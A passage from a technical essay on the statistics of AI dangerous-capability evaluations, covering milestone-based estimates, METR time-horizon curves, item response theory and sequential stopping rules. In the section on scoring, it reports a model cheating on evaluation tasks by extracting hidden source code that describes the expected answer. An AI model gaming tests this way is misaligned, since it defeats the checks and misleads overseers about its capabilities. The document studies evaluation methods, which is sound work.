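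Phuong and colleagues use a Bayesian version with a uniform prior for each milestone. For the same results, it gives an average estimate of 3.1% and a 97.5% probability that the true rate is below about 9%. After ten failed whole attempts, that upper limit is 28%.

Højmark and colleagues prove that the product never has a higher variance than the direct estimate if evaluators make as many runs at each milestone as they would have made of the whole task. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the result also holds with the exact one. A longer post on the same project, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, simulates the task with two milestones, each of which the agent passes one time in 20. The variance was 9.5 times lower with 100 runs at each milestone than with 100 runs of the whole task.

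The post treats the two designs as using about the same resources, which is reasonable if an agent that has failed keeps working until its budget runs out. If runs stop as soon as they fail, the evaluators could do about 190 whole runs with the resources the milestone test uses, and the milestone test's advantage shrinks to a factor of about five. Either way, the gain is largest when success is rare, as it usually is at the hardest level.

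### Turning an expert's help into a probability

If an agent fails every attempt at one milestone, the plain product is zero. For these cases, Phuong and colleagues propose expert best-of-N. Before each action, the model generates N possible responses, and the evaluators sort them by the probability the model assigns them, highest first. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first response that seems likely to make progress, and the agent continues from there.

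The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received. If the expert picks response number i, the method counts this help as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). The first response has probability 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. These fractions add up to 1 over an endless list, so they form a probability distribution over positions. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen responses over all the agent's actions gives the estimate for the task. If the expert picks responses 1, 1, 3 and 2, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 288.

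With expert best-of-N, even a trivial action halves the estimate. Højmark and colleagues compare the method with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. Importance sampling deliberately makes the event more common, then multiplies each result by a correction factor, the true probability of what happened divided by its probability under the altered procedure. If almost every response would make progress, the expert's choice hardly changes the chance of progress, so the factor should be close to 1, but expert best-of-N never uses one above 1/2.

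Recalibrating the scores afterwards wouldn't solve this. Each trivial action added to the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds at least one bit without making the task noticeably harder. With enough of these actions, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, and no formula can convert that number into the right success rate for both.

The method can also overestimate the model's chance of success. With 16 responses per action, the smallest possible factor is 1/272, even if the model had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing the response that the expert picked.

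### Testing both methods against whole runs

Højmark and colleagues tested the methods on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. Many of the tasks were adapted from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. The agents had to run code, work through files or solve logic and mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted the other four. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and also made 100 runs at each milestone. The milestone runs generally started from a randomly chosen successful run of the previous milestone instead of a human-written solution.

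Under the first definition of success, a run counted only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order. The true success rate was then inside the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. The second definition considered only the final answer, which is what usually matters in practice. The table compares both methods with the success rate under this second definition.

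| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of its interval | Expert best-of-N | Success rate in whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Debug a program | 36% | 45% | 5% | 40% |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | 18% | 23% | under 0.1% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 67% | 75% | 14% | 76% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 32% | 40% | 2% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt through files | 39% | 48% | 0.4% | 79% |
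| Food sales table | 77% | 84% | 6% | 95% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 25% | 33% | 2% | 29% |
| Volume of freon | 56% | 65% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% | 97% | 0.4% | 96% |

The milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and on seven of them the success rate was above the upper end of the interval. For two of the seven, the marathon and Collatz tasks, the gap was less than two points, which is within the error of a rate measured from 100 runs. The scavenger hunt and the freon task are much more worrying because their success rates were more than 25 points above the upper end.

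The estimates are too low because they count only one route to the answer. In the longer post, the team describes a model that calculated in marathons per hour when the milestone used kilometres per hour. In another task, a model that failed the earlier milestones could still guess the right one of 12 possible answers. Milestones can also impose an order that the task doesn't need. In a DeepMind task about building a product, the milestones put signing up for a service before installing a piece of software, but the agent could have installed the software first. Højmark and colleagues picked tasks whose steps depend closely on each other, so the bias is probably larger on open-ended work. For a ceiling claim, an estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it makes a model look safer than it is.

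Expert best-of-N did far worse. Its estimates were only weakly related to the actual success rates and were too low on every task. On the doubling task, which has eight milestones, GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what the formula gives for eight first choices in a row. Each estimate was an average over only three expert-guided runs, excluding any that failed despite the expert's help. Excluding failed runs can only raise the average, so it doesn't explain the low estimates.

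The team also tried a variant in which the expert counts how many of the responses would make progress, so that 7 out of 10 gives a factor of about 70%. This came closer on most tasks, giving 36% on the Secret Santa puzzle but still only 24% on the freon task. The post concludes that none of these methods except running the whole task is reliable enough for critical decisions.

All but one of the tasks in these tests had a final-answer success rate of 25% or more, whereas the methods are meant for much rarer successes. The exception was the program-modification task, where one of 100 runs succeeded under the strict grading. The post calls its milestone estimate of 0.1% for this task a significant outlier, but a task with a true rate of 0.3% would have a 26% chance of at least one success in 100 runs.

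### What forty failures say about a long campaign

Multiplying probabilities across milestones can turn a small number of failures into a very strong claim. In Phuong and colleagues' "Implement paper" task, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided attempts at each of four milestones. The reported upper bound on the chance of completing the whole task in one attempt was below 1 in 2,700.

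But a real attacker may try many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use the same forty failures to calculate how many step attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. A step attempt is one try at one milestone. The number, calculated at 97.5% confidence, depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

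The calculation starts with the success rates that could plausibly have produced forty failures. If the rate is the same at every milestone, the highest plausible rate is 8.8%, at which forty failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time. Suppose first that every failure sends the agent back to the start. The agent then needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. In B step attempts, such a streak could end in B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%. This stays below 1% for up to 169 step attempts. The calculation includes some streaks that can't occur, because the agent can begin a new one only after a restart. A computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185.

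If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs four successes in total, not four in a row. With an 8.8% chance of success on each step attempt, its chance of getting all four is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same record therefore supports a limit of only 10 step attempts. If the agent made forty, as many as the evaluators made, its chance of completing the task could be as high as 47%.

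The table shows how the limits change with the size of the test, for the same risk of 1% and the same confidence.

| Milestones | Failures at each, no successes | Limit if every failure resets the task | Limit if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 step attempts | 6 step attempts |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

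With four milestones, if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is roughly the number of failures at each milestone, so doubling the failures about doubles the limit. If every failure resets the task, the same doubling raises the limit about fifteenfold. The number of milestones matters even more, and it is partly the evaluators' choice. Cutting a task into six pieces instead of four makes a record with no passes look far more impressive. But smaller pieces are also easier, so the agent is more likely to pass at least one.

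Most real attacks probably fall between the two cases. An intruder who has stolen a password still has it after a later failure, unless defenders notice and change it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cover tasks with checkpoints, where a failure erases only the progress since the last checkpoint. If the agent can make enough attempts to almost certainly get through the short stretches between checkpoints, the risk depends on the long stretches, and evaluators should run nearly all their tests on those. On AISI's early ranges, where alarms carried no penalty, a failed step presumably used up little more than tokens. Evaluators of a similar range should therefore use the lower limit unless they have evidence that failures undo progress.

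### When the prepared states mislead

All these limits depend on the assumption that the success rate from a prepared state is at least as high as the rate from any state the agent would reach by itself, whatever happened on the way. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the test itself doesn't check it.

The program-modification task shows how much the starting state can affect the estimate. Only seven of 100 runs passed its first milestone, and their solutions were poor. Starting the second milestone from those solutions gave the overall estimate of 0.1%, while starting it from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. A human solution can also make the next milestone harder, because an agent may do better with tools and notes it has set up itself than when continuing someone else's half-finished work. In that case, the milestone test understates the danger.

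Success at different milestones may also have a common cause. Suppose the agent succeeds at every step when prompted in a certain way and fails at every step otherwise, and 8.8% of users prompt it that way. If each test run reflects a randomly chosen user, the success rate at every milestone is 8.8%, and forty failures in a row are still just plausible. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.006%, but the real chance that a user completes the task is 8.8%, nearly 1,500 times as high. The chance of success in a single attempt at the whole task would then exceed the 1% limit. The assumption can also fail in other ways, such as when the agent learns from its earlier attempts. If a route skips a milestone, the model behind the calculation doesn't apply at all.

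Evaluators can report a safer bound that doesn't multiply probabilities across milestones. If starting partway through is no harder than doing the whole task, forty failures at the milestones are at least as strong evidence as forty failures at the whole task, which gives an upper bound of 8.8% on the success rate per attempt. This is much weaker than 1 in 2,700, but it doesn't require the milestones to be independent, and it is still tighter than the 31% bound from ten failed attempts at the whole task at the same confidence level.

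Evaluators can also test the transport assumption, that the agent succeeds as often from prepared states as from states it reaches itself, by comparing the two success rates at milestones it sometimes reaches unaided. They can't do this at milestones it has never reached unaided. If it has never reached any, they can't test the assumption anywhere beyond the start of the task.

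## Estimating the hardest level from results on easier ones

Evaluators can use results from easier tasks, which are far more plentiful. In the invented test, 120 of the 125 tasks are below level four. If success falls smoothly as tasks get harder, evaluators can fit a curve to all 125 results and use it to estimate the success rate at level four. This usually gives a much narrower interval than the five level-four tasks alone would, but the interval is trustworthy only if the curve keeps its shape at the hardest level, where there is little data to check it.

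### METR's curve

The best-known estimates of this kind come from METR, which measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled human needs to finish it. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). If a task takes a human time t, the curve gives the AI model's chance of success as

σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

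With natural logarithms, this equals 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Each AI model has its own h and β. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β, so a larger slope β means success falls faster as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon, the length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

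For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. β is therefore about 0.6, so the odds of success fall by a factor of only about 1.5 with each doubling of task length. On this curve, the model has a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task.

To fit the curve, METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. It then finds the h and β that make the model's observed success rates on the tasks most likely. Each task contributes one success rate, so extra attempts at a task don't give it more weight.

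Some tasks are related, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, so METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, a compromise between 16 (if the tasks had nothing in common) and one (if they were copies of each other). The suite has about 80 families of one to 20 tasks each.

METR calculates the confidence interval with a three-stage bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then redraws tasks within each chosen family, and attempts within each chosen task. The three stages account, in order, for the possibility that METR might have built different kinds of task, for differences between tasks in a family, and for luck in the runs. METR refits the curve to each resampled data set and takes the middle 95% of the resulting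 horizons as the interval. Because the bootstrap can only redraw tasks that METR has built, the interval can't account for unexpected results on longer tasks.

### Where the tasks run out

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the larger suite, Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon hardly changed, from 4.8 to 5.3 hours, but the interval shrank from 1.8–21 hours to 2.8–12 hours. This gain in precision is real because it comes from new observations near the length being estimated.

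METR's progress report for February (METR, 2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

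The lower end of the Mythos interval is more trustworthy than the upper end. The suite has tasks both shorter and longer than 8.5 hours, but 55 hours is nearly twice the length of its longest task, so the curve's value there depends on the assumption that success keeps falling at the same rate. If the threshold for a crossing were a 50% chance of success on eight-hour tasks, the whole interval would lie above it, and some data would support declaring a crossing. The whole interval would lie below a 60-hour threshold, but nobody has tested the model on tasks close to that length. A fitted curve therefore supports a declared crossing better than a ceiling claim, which depends on the upper end.

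The human times for the longest tasks are also mostly estimates, since METR has measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### How much the analysis matters

Alexander Barry tried many other ways to analyse the same runs in a March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. He focused on Opus 4.6 because it was then the model closest to the end of the suite. The table gives the model's 50% horizon under several of these analyses.

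| Change to the analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope for all AI models | about 8.4 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Leave out the public tasks and correct for noise | 5.3 hours |

The second row is the strangest, because better results lower the estimate. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that should be trivial for it. The fitting method penalizes a failure about ten times as heavily where the curve predicts 99.9% success as where it predicts 50%, so these failures flatten the curve. Because a single β sets the slope of the whole curve, it is flatter for long tasks too, which moves the 50% point out to 12 hours. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at nine hours.

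The effect is larger for longer tasks. For a task that takes a working month (167 hours), the original curve gives Opus 4.6 about a 17% chance of success, compared with about 6% after the change to the short tasks. The difference comes entirely from tasks under 15 minutes, and neither estimate is based on any task longer than 30 hours.

Besides the logistic formula, Barry tried curves with thicker tails, splines (flexible curves made of joined pieces) and simple rolling averages. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. He tested each curve by leaving out one family at a time and predicting the results on it. The version with a common slope for all AI models predicted best, so its estimate of 8.4 hours is at least as credible as the official 12.

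Until that month, METR's software had also mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Leaving out the public tasks, which are 34 of the 228, lowers the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. For most models, the change is between 5% and 10%. The public tasks that mattered most were a few long machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 solved one of them every time, for example, while Opus 4.5 never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones that mattered most. Barry thinks the model is just unusually good at this type of research. If he is right, a few tasks that suit one model's strengths can add nearly five hours to its estimated horizon.

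Barry trusts the human times least of any part of the analysis. He found that 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. With that much noise, METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that appear longest. Capping task lengths at eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%. Barry also used SIMEX, which adds noise, measures how much the horizon rises, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. This gave 7.6 hours, but he couldn't rule out corrections ranging from none to a 60% cut.

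An opposing effect would make the AI models' horizons too low. METR calculates a task's length only from the times of the humans who succeeded, and on the longest tasks more than half often failed. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out, this makes those tasks look shorter than they are. Nobody seems to know which of the two effects is larger.

Barry emphasises that reasonable choices mostly keep the estimate inside METR's published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. He thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. That seems right, but most of his alternatives lower the 50% horizon, so their effects don't cancel out as random errors would. For a safety test, overestimating the horizon is at least less dangerous than underestimating it.

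### When the scoring decides the result

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unreliable a curve can be when the results on the longest tasks are in doubt. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

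| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Every row uses the same runs. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the informative long tasks, so there was little left to constrain the curve at long task lengths. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time human work, while the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours.

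Each rule is defensible, because a model that cheated might have failed or succeeded if it had tried honestly. Counting cheating as failure gives a cautious estimate of what the model has shown it can do, but could understate what it is able to do. Counting it as success credits the model with solving problems it bypassed. METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but based this on other benchmark scores and the long-run trend in AI capabilities, not on the fitted curve.

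### The objection about 14 tasks

In December 2025, before these problems with the newest models, one critic argued that people were drawing far too much from METR's results. The leading models had progressed that year mostly between time horizons of one and four hours, and the suite then had only 14 tasks of that length. That looked like a very small basis for arguments about when human-level AI would arrive and which research to prioritise, which people were using the chart to make.

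The critic's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. Its 50% horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it solved none of the tasks between two and four hours. That range had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity challenges. The critic also noted that descriptions of the tasks were public, so a developer could improve its model's score, even unintentionally, by training on similar work. Each model's overall accuracy was also enough to recover much the same trend, without knowing which tasks it had solved. In that case, the horizon mostly reflects a model's average score and gives little information about long tasks in particular.

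METR accepts a good deal of this. Thomas Kwa, replying for METR in January 2026 to critics in general, wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He agreed that the shortage of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem. The larger suite came out the same month. (The 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the old suite are a different 14 from the critic's.)

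Kwa's main defence is that the trend matters more than any single model's horizon. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon, so the error would largely cancel in comparisons between models, as it did in *UNSATZ*. The trend also covers task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000, so even a large error in the human times changes the rate of growth only a little.

This is a good defence of the claim that horizons have grown exponentially, but it gives much less support to a verdict about the hardest level. That verdict compares one model with a fixed threshold, so an error shared by all models doesn't cancel out. The trend also becomes uncertain when extended. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four shapes of growth fit the data equally well. The horizon reaches 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late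 2033 under one of them, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 under another.

### Learning difficulty from the results

METR's curve assumes that human time measures difficulty for an AI model. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests taken by people, drops that assumption and learns how hard each task is from who solves it. In a common version, the chance of success is

σ(a × (ability − difficulty)).

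The method jointly estimates an ability for each AI model and, for each task, a difficulty and a value a, which sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If good models keep failing a task that takes humans ten minutes, its estimated difficulty rises, and later failures on it count less against a new model. METR chose not to do this partly because one model's score would then depend on how others had performed, and partly because abilities have no natural unit, whereas hours are easy to understand.

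At the hardest level, the method can't determine a task's difficulty from the results alone if no model has ever solved the task. The results show that such a task is hard, but raising its assumed difficulty always improves the fit, so any finite estimate comes from an assumption about which difficulties are plausible. The same problem arises when estimating the ability of a model that solves every task.

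Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, combine the two approaches and apply them to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In their fuller version, a task's difficulty is

f(log of human time) + an effect for its family + a deviation of its own.

The function f is the same for all the AI models and can bend wherever needed to fit the data. Their statistical model is hierarchical, meaning that it treats individual tasks as draws from a wider distribution whose average and spread are also estimated from the data. Family effects replace METR's 1/√n weights. Another setting allows repeated attempts to agree more often than chance would explain, as they do in the data. If attempts were independent once you knew the task's human time, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one AI model at one task would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are.

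The fitted function f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. METR's formula can't show this because it fits a straight line to the whole range.

To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their estimates were more accurate than a version of METR's curve with a common slope on all 12 of their accuracy measures. But most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curves were almost identical for the strongest models.

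Even this flexible approach has no data beyond the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason in advance why longer tasks should continue the pattern, and that f might turn flat or steep again. If it were flat past 30 hours, a model that had just mastered 30-hour tasks could also manage much longer ones, and a ceiling claim based on the old slope would be wrong. This is more plausible because f is already flat between 2 and 30 minutes, within the range that METR can observe.

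### When borrowing from easier tasks is justified

The invented test shows how much precision the extra results can seem to add. Suppose the model makes one attempt at each task, and the fitted curve gives success rates of 99%, 90%, 70% and 40% at the four levels. On a logistic curve, the information an attempt provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. An attempt at a task with a 99% success rate therefore provides only 4% as much information as one at a task with a 50% success rate. But there are so many easier tasks that together they provide seven eighths of the information.

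If evaluators treat the gaps in difficulty between levels as known, the 95% interval for the success rate at level four is 26% to 56%. This is about as narrow as the interval from 40 level-four tasks would be. By themselves, the five actual level-four tasks, of which the model solved two, give a Wilson interval of 12% to 77%.

Suppose level four needs a skill that the lower levels never test, such as staying unnoticed by defenders, and this lowers the model's odds of success there by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The true success rate is then 20%, which is outside the narrow interval but inside the wide one. The level-four results probably wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a model with a 20% success rate solves two or more of five tasks about a quarter of the time. The assumption about the gap narrowed the interval as much as 35 more tasks would have, but without the evidence those tasks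 would have provided.

The narrow interval would be justified if the gap in difficulty between levels three and four had been measured. If several earlier models had each solved some level-four tasks and failed others, evaluators could use their results to estimate how much harder level four is than level three, and a new model's performance at level three would then be evidence about level four. The evaluators would still have to add the uncertainty in the gap to the interval. They would also be assuming that the new model's strengths are similar to those of the earlier models. A single ability score can miss a strength that matters, as the example of Opus 4.6 and its long research tasks shows.

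Estimating from easier levels helps least for the first model to reach the hardest level. Earlier models have nearly always failed at that level, so their results provide almost no information about the size of the gap between it and the easier ones.

Hierarchical models also share information between tasks at the same level, by pulling each task's estimate towards the average. In one simple version, the estimate for a task with k successes in n attempts is

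(k + m × average)/(n + m), where m = (1 − ρ)/ρ

and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. Task E in the invented test had no successes in six attempts, and the average over the five tasks was 63%. If ρ is two thirds, the estimate for E is about 5%. If ρ is 0.1, it is 38%, because tasks that barely differ should have nearly the same success rate. The results on tasks A to E, mostly all or nothing, clearly favour the higher ρ. But if all thirty attempts had failed, they would offer almost no guidance, and the evaluators would have to take ρ from the easier levels. That is reasonable for levels made in the same way, and doubtful if level four consists of one-off simulations and the rest are short puzzles.

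Evaluators can test some of these assumptions before relying on them. Barry and Nguyen and Fithian both left out whole families of tasks, which is a fair way to check predictions for new tasks of familiar lengths. But neither check singles out the longest tasks, so both provide little evidence about extrapolation. A more relevant check for a ceiling claim would be to hide the results from the hardest level that has plenty of tasks, predict them from the levels below, and measure the error. In the invented test, that means predicting results on the 20 tasks at level three from the 100 easier ones. A large error would be a strong reason not to trust the same curve at level four, while an accurate prediction would be only mildly reassuring, since the curve could still bend one level later.

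Until there is such evidence, evaluators could publish the wide interval from the hard tasks next to the narrow one from the curve. If both intervals are entirely on the same side of the threshold, the choice of curve hardly matters. If the wide interval includes the threshold and the narrow one doesn't, the verdict depends on an assumption about tasks that nobody has run, and the evaluators should state that assumption.

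## Stopping a test early without false confidence

At 15.4 hours each, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, thirty runs one after another would last 19 days. If the first twelve all fail, few evaluators will want to pay for the other eighteen. If the first ten are inconclusive, they may want to add ten more. Both decisions are reasonable, but they depend on the results so far, and an ordinary confidence interval assumes that the number of attempts does not. A sequential test checks the results as they arrive and stops by a rule fixed beforehand, which keeps its error rates under control. (Evaluators who run all thirty attempts at once finish much sooner, but then there is nothing left to stop. Batches of five or ten are a compromise.)

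### How repeated checking raises the error rate

Suppose p is exactly 50% on some task, and evaluators test whether it differs from 50%. If they compute one Clopper-Pearson interval after 30 attempts, it wrongly excludes 50% in 4.3% of tests. If they compute the interval after every attempt and stop as soon as it excludes 50%, they reach a wrong conclusion in 13% of tests. Each extra check is another chance for a run of unusual results to produce an error, and stopping then rules out later attempts that might have corrected it.

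Testing for a difference repeatedly as results come in raises the chance of a false finding. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) reports that if investigators compare two equally good treatments at the 5% level each time they look at the data, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. The same problem affects comparisons of AI models. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times as results came in. Ordinary methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the simulated runs.

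Extending a test in response to its results makes false positives more likely, just as cutting it short does. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* describes researchers who add participants whenever a result falls short of significance. They often regard this as a legitimate way to increase power, without realising that each new significance test adds to the false positives.

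One remedy is to decide in advance when to check the results and to require stronger evidence at each check. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, Pocock's method requires a p-value below 1.58% at every check if there are five checks, and below 1.06% if there are ten. In his example, a lymphoma trial analysed five times, the difference between two drug combinations had a final p-value below 5% but not below 1.58%, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* compares Pocock's method with one by O'Brien and Fleming, which makes it much harder to stop early but easier to pass the final check. O'Brien and Fleming's method seems better for evaluators who expect to finish the test and want to stop early only if the results are extreme.

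### Wald's test, worked through

The mathematician Abraham Wald went further in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test, which lets testers check the results after every attempt. It compares two values of p chosen in advance. For example, p = 20% could count as crossed and p = 2% as clearly not crossed, with a 5% chance of error allowed in each case.

A success is ten times as likely at 20% as at 2%. A failure is slightly less likely, by a factor of 0.80/0.98, or 0.82. The test multiplies these factors together as results arrive. It is easier to add their natural logarithms, which are +2.30 for a success and −0.20 for a failure:

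log ratio = 2.30 × successes − 0.20 × failures.

The evaluators continue while the log ratio stays between −2.94 and 2.94. The upper boundary is ln(0.95/0.05), where the results are 19 times as likely under a 20% success rate as under a 2% success rate. If the first fourteen attempts fail, the log ratio is −2.84 and the test continues. A fifteenth failure lowers it to −3.04, and the test ends with the verdict "not crossed".

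| Successes so far | "Crossed" if failures number at most | "Not crossed" once failures reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no verdict possible | 15 |
| 1 | no verdict possible | 26 |
| 2 | 8 | 38 |
| 3 | 19 | 49 |

One success, even on the first attempt, is not enough to conclude that a model has reached the top level, because a model with p = 2% will sometimes succeed by chance. Two successes are enough if no more than eight failures came before the second. Each success also adds about eleven to the number of failures needed to conclude that the model has not reached the top level.

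In a conventional test with similar error rates, evaluators would make 30 attempts and declare a crossing if at least three succeeded. They would wrongly declare a crossing 2.2% of the time at p = 2% and miss one 4.4% of the time at p = 20%. The sequential test's error rates are also below 5%, at 2.3% and 4.7%, because Wald's boundaries are slightly conservative. For a fair comparison, the evaluators should also end the conventional test once its result is certain, such as after the third success.

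| True p | Average attempts, sequential test | Average attempts, 30-attempt test ended once its verdict is certain | Chance that the sequential test declares a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 28 | 2.3% |
| 8% | 25 | 25 | 44% |
| 20% | 12 | 15 | 95% |

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi state that their sequential version of the absence test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average, with the same guarantees, when the capability is truly absent. The example is consistent with this. At p = 2%, the average falls from a full 30 attempts to 19, a saving of 37%, or about a third compared with a conventional test that stops once its result is certain. But at p = 8%, there is no saving, and about a quarter of the sequential tests run past 30 attempts.

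Wald's test has no upper limit on its length. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this as a possible reason the test was never widely adopted in medicine, since a trial might never reach a decision if the truth lies between the two hypotheses. Evaluators can set a maximum length and report the test as inconclusive if it reaches that length without a decision, which cannot increase either error rate.

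The 5% error guarantees do not cover success rates between 2% and 20%, and at p = 8% the verdict is close to a coin toss. A verdict of "not crossed" also does not mean that p is 2%. After fifteen straight failures, the ordinary one-sided upper bound on p is still 18%, and a model with p = 10% would produce that record about one time in five. Evaluators who would be alarmed by a 10% success rate should set the "crossed" value at 10% instead of 20%. Testing 2% against 10% takes 35 straight failures to reach a verdict of "not crossed".

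### Bets against a claim

Wald's boundaries suit a choice between two values. Newer methods let evaluators stop for any reason, such as a deadline or an exhausted budget, and resume later. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) applied this idea to companies' online experiments comparing two versions of a web page, because staff watch the results continuously and act on them.

A gambler who doubts the claim that p is at most 2% starts with $1 and, before each attempt, bets that it will succeed, at odds that would be fair if p were exactly 2%. One such bet multiplies the gambler's money by 10 after a success and by about 0.82 after a failure. If p is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.82, which is 1 after rounding, so the gambler breaks even on average. If p is lower, the gambler loses on average. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the claim. The gambler's wealth is called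 an e-value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5% if the claim is true.

The evaluators can check the results after each attempt because the 5% covers all the checks together. The multipliers 10 and 0.82 are the same as in Wald's test, so the two methods give nearly the same result here. The gambler reaches $20 after two successes with at most seven failures, while Wald's rule allows eight. A second gambler, who bets on failure against the claim that p is at least 20%, reaches $20 after fifteen straight failures.

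Someone who bets everything on failure each time multiplies their money by 1/0.8 with each failure and passes $20 after fourteen in a row, one fewer than before. But a single success loses all the money, and no later run of failures can win it back.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each attempt, that has a 95% probability of containing the true value in every interval. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) credits the statistician Herbert Robbins and his colleagues with pioneering it. One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a separate gambler betting against each possible success rate p, starting with $1, and to keep the values of p whose gamblers have not yet reached $20. In a simple version, each gambler spreads the initial dollar evenly over all possible success rates. After k successes in n attempts, the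 interval contains every p at which a count of exactly k has a probability above 1 in 20 × (n + 1).

| Result | Ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval | Confidence sequence at the same point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 0% to 42% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 4% to 73% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | 63% to 100% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 12% | 0% to 19% |

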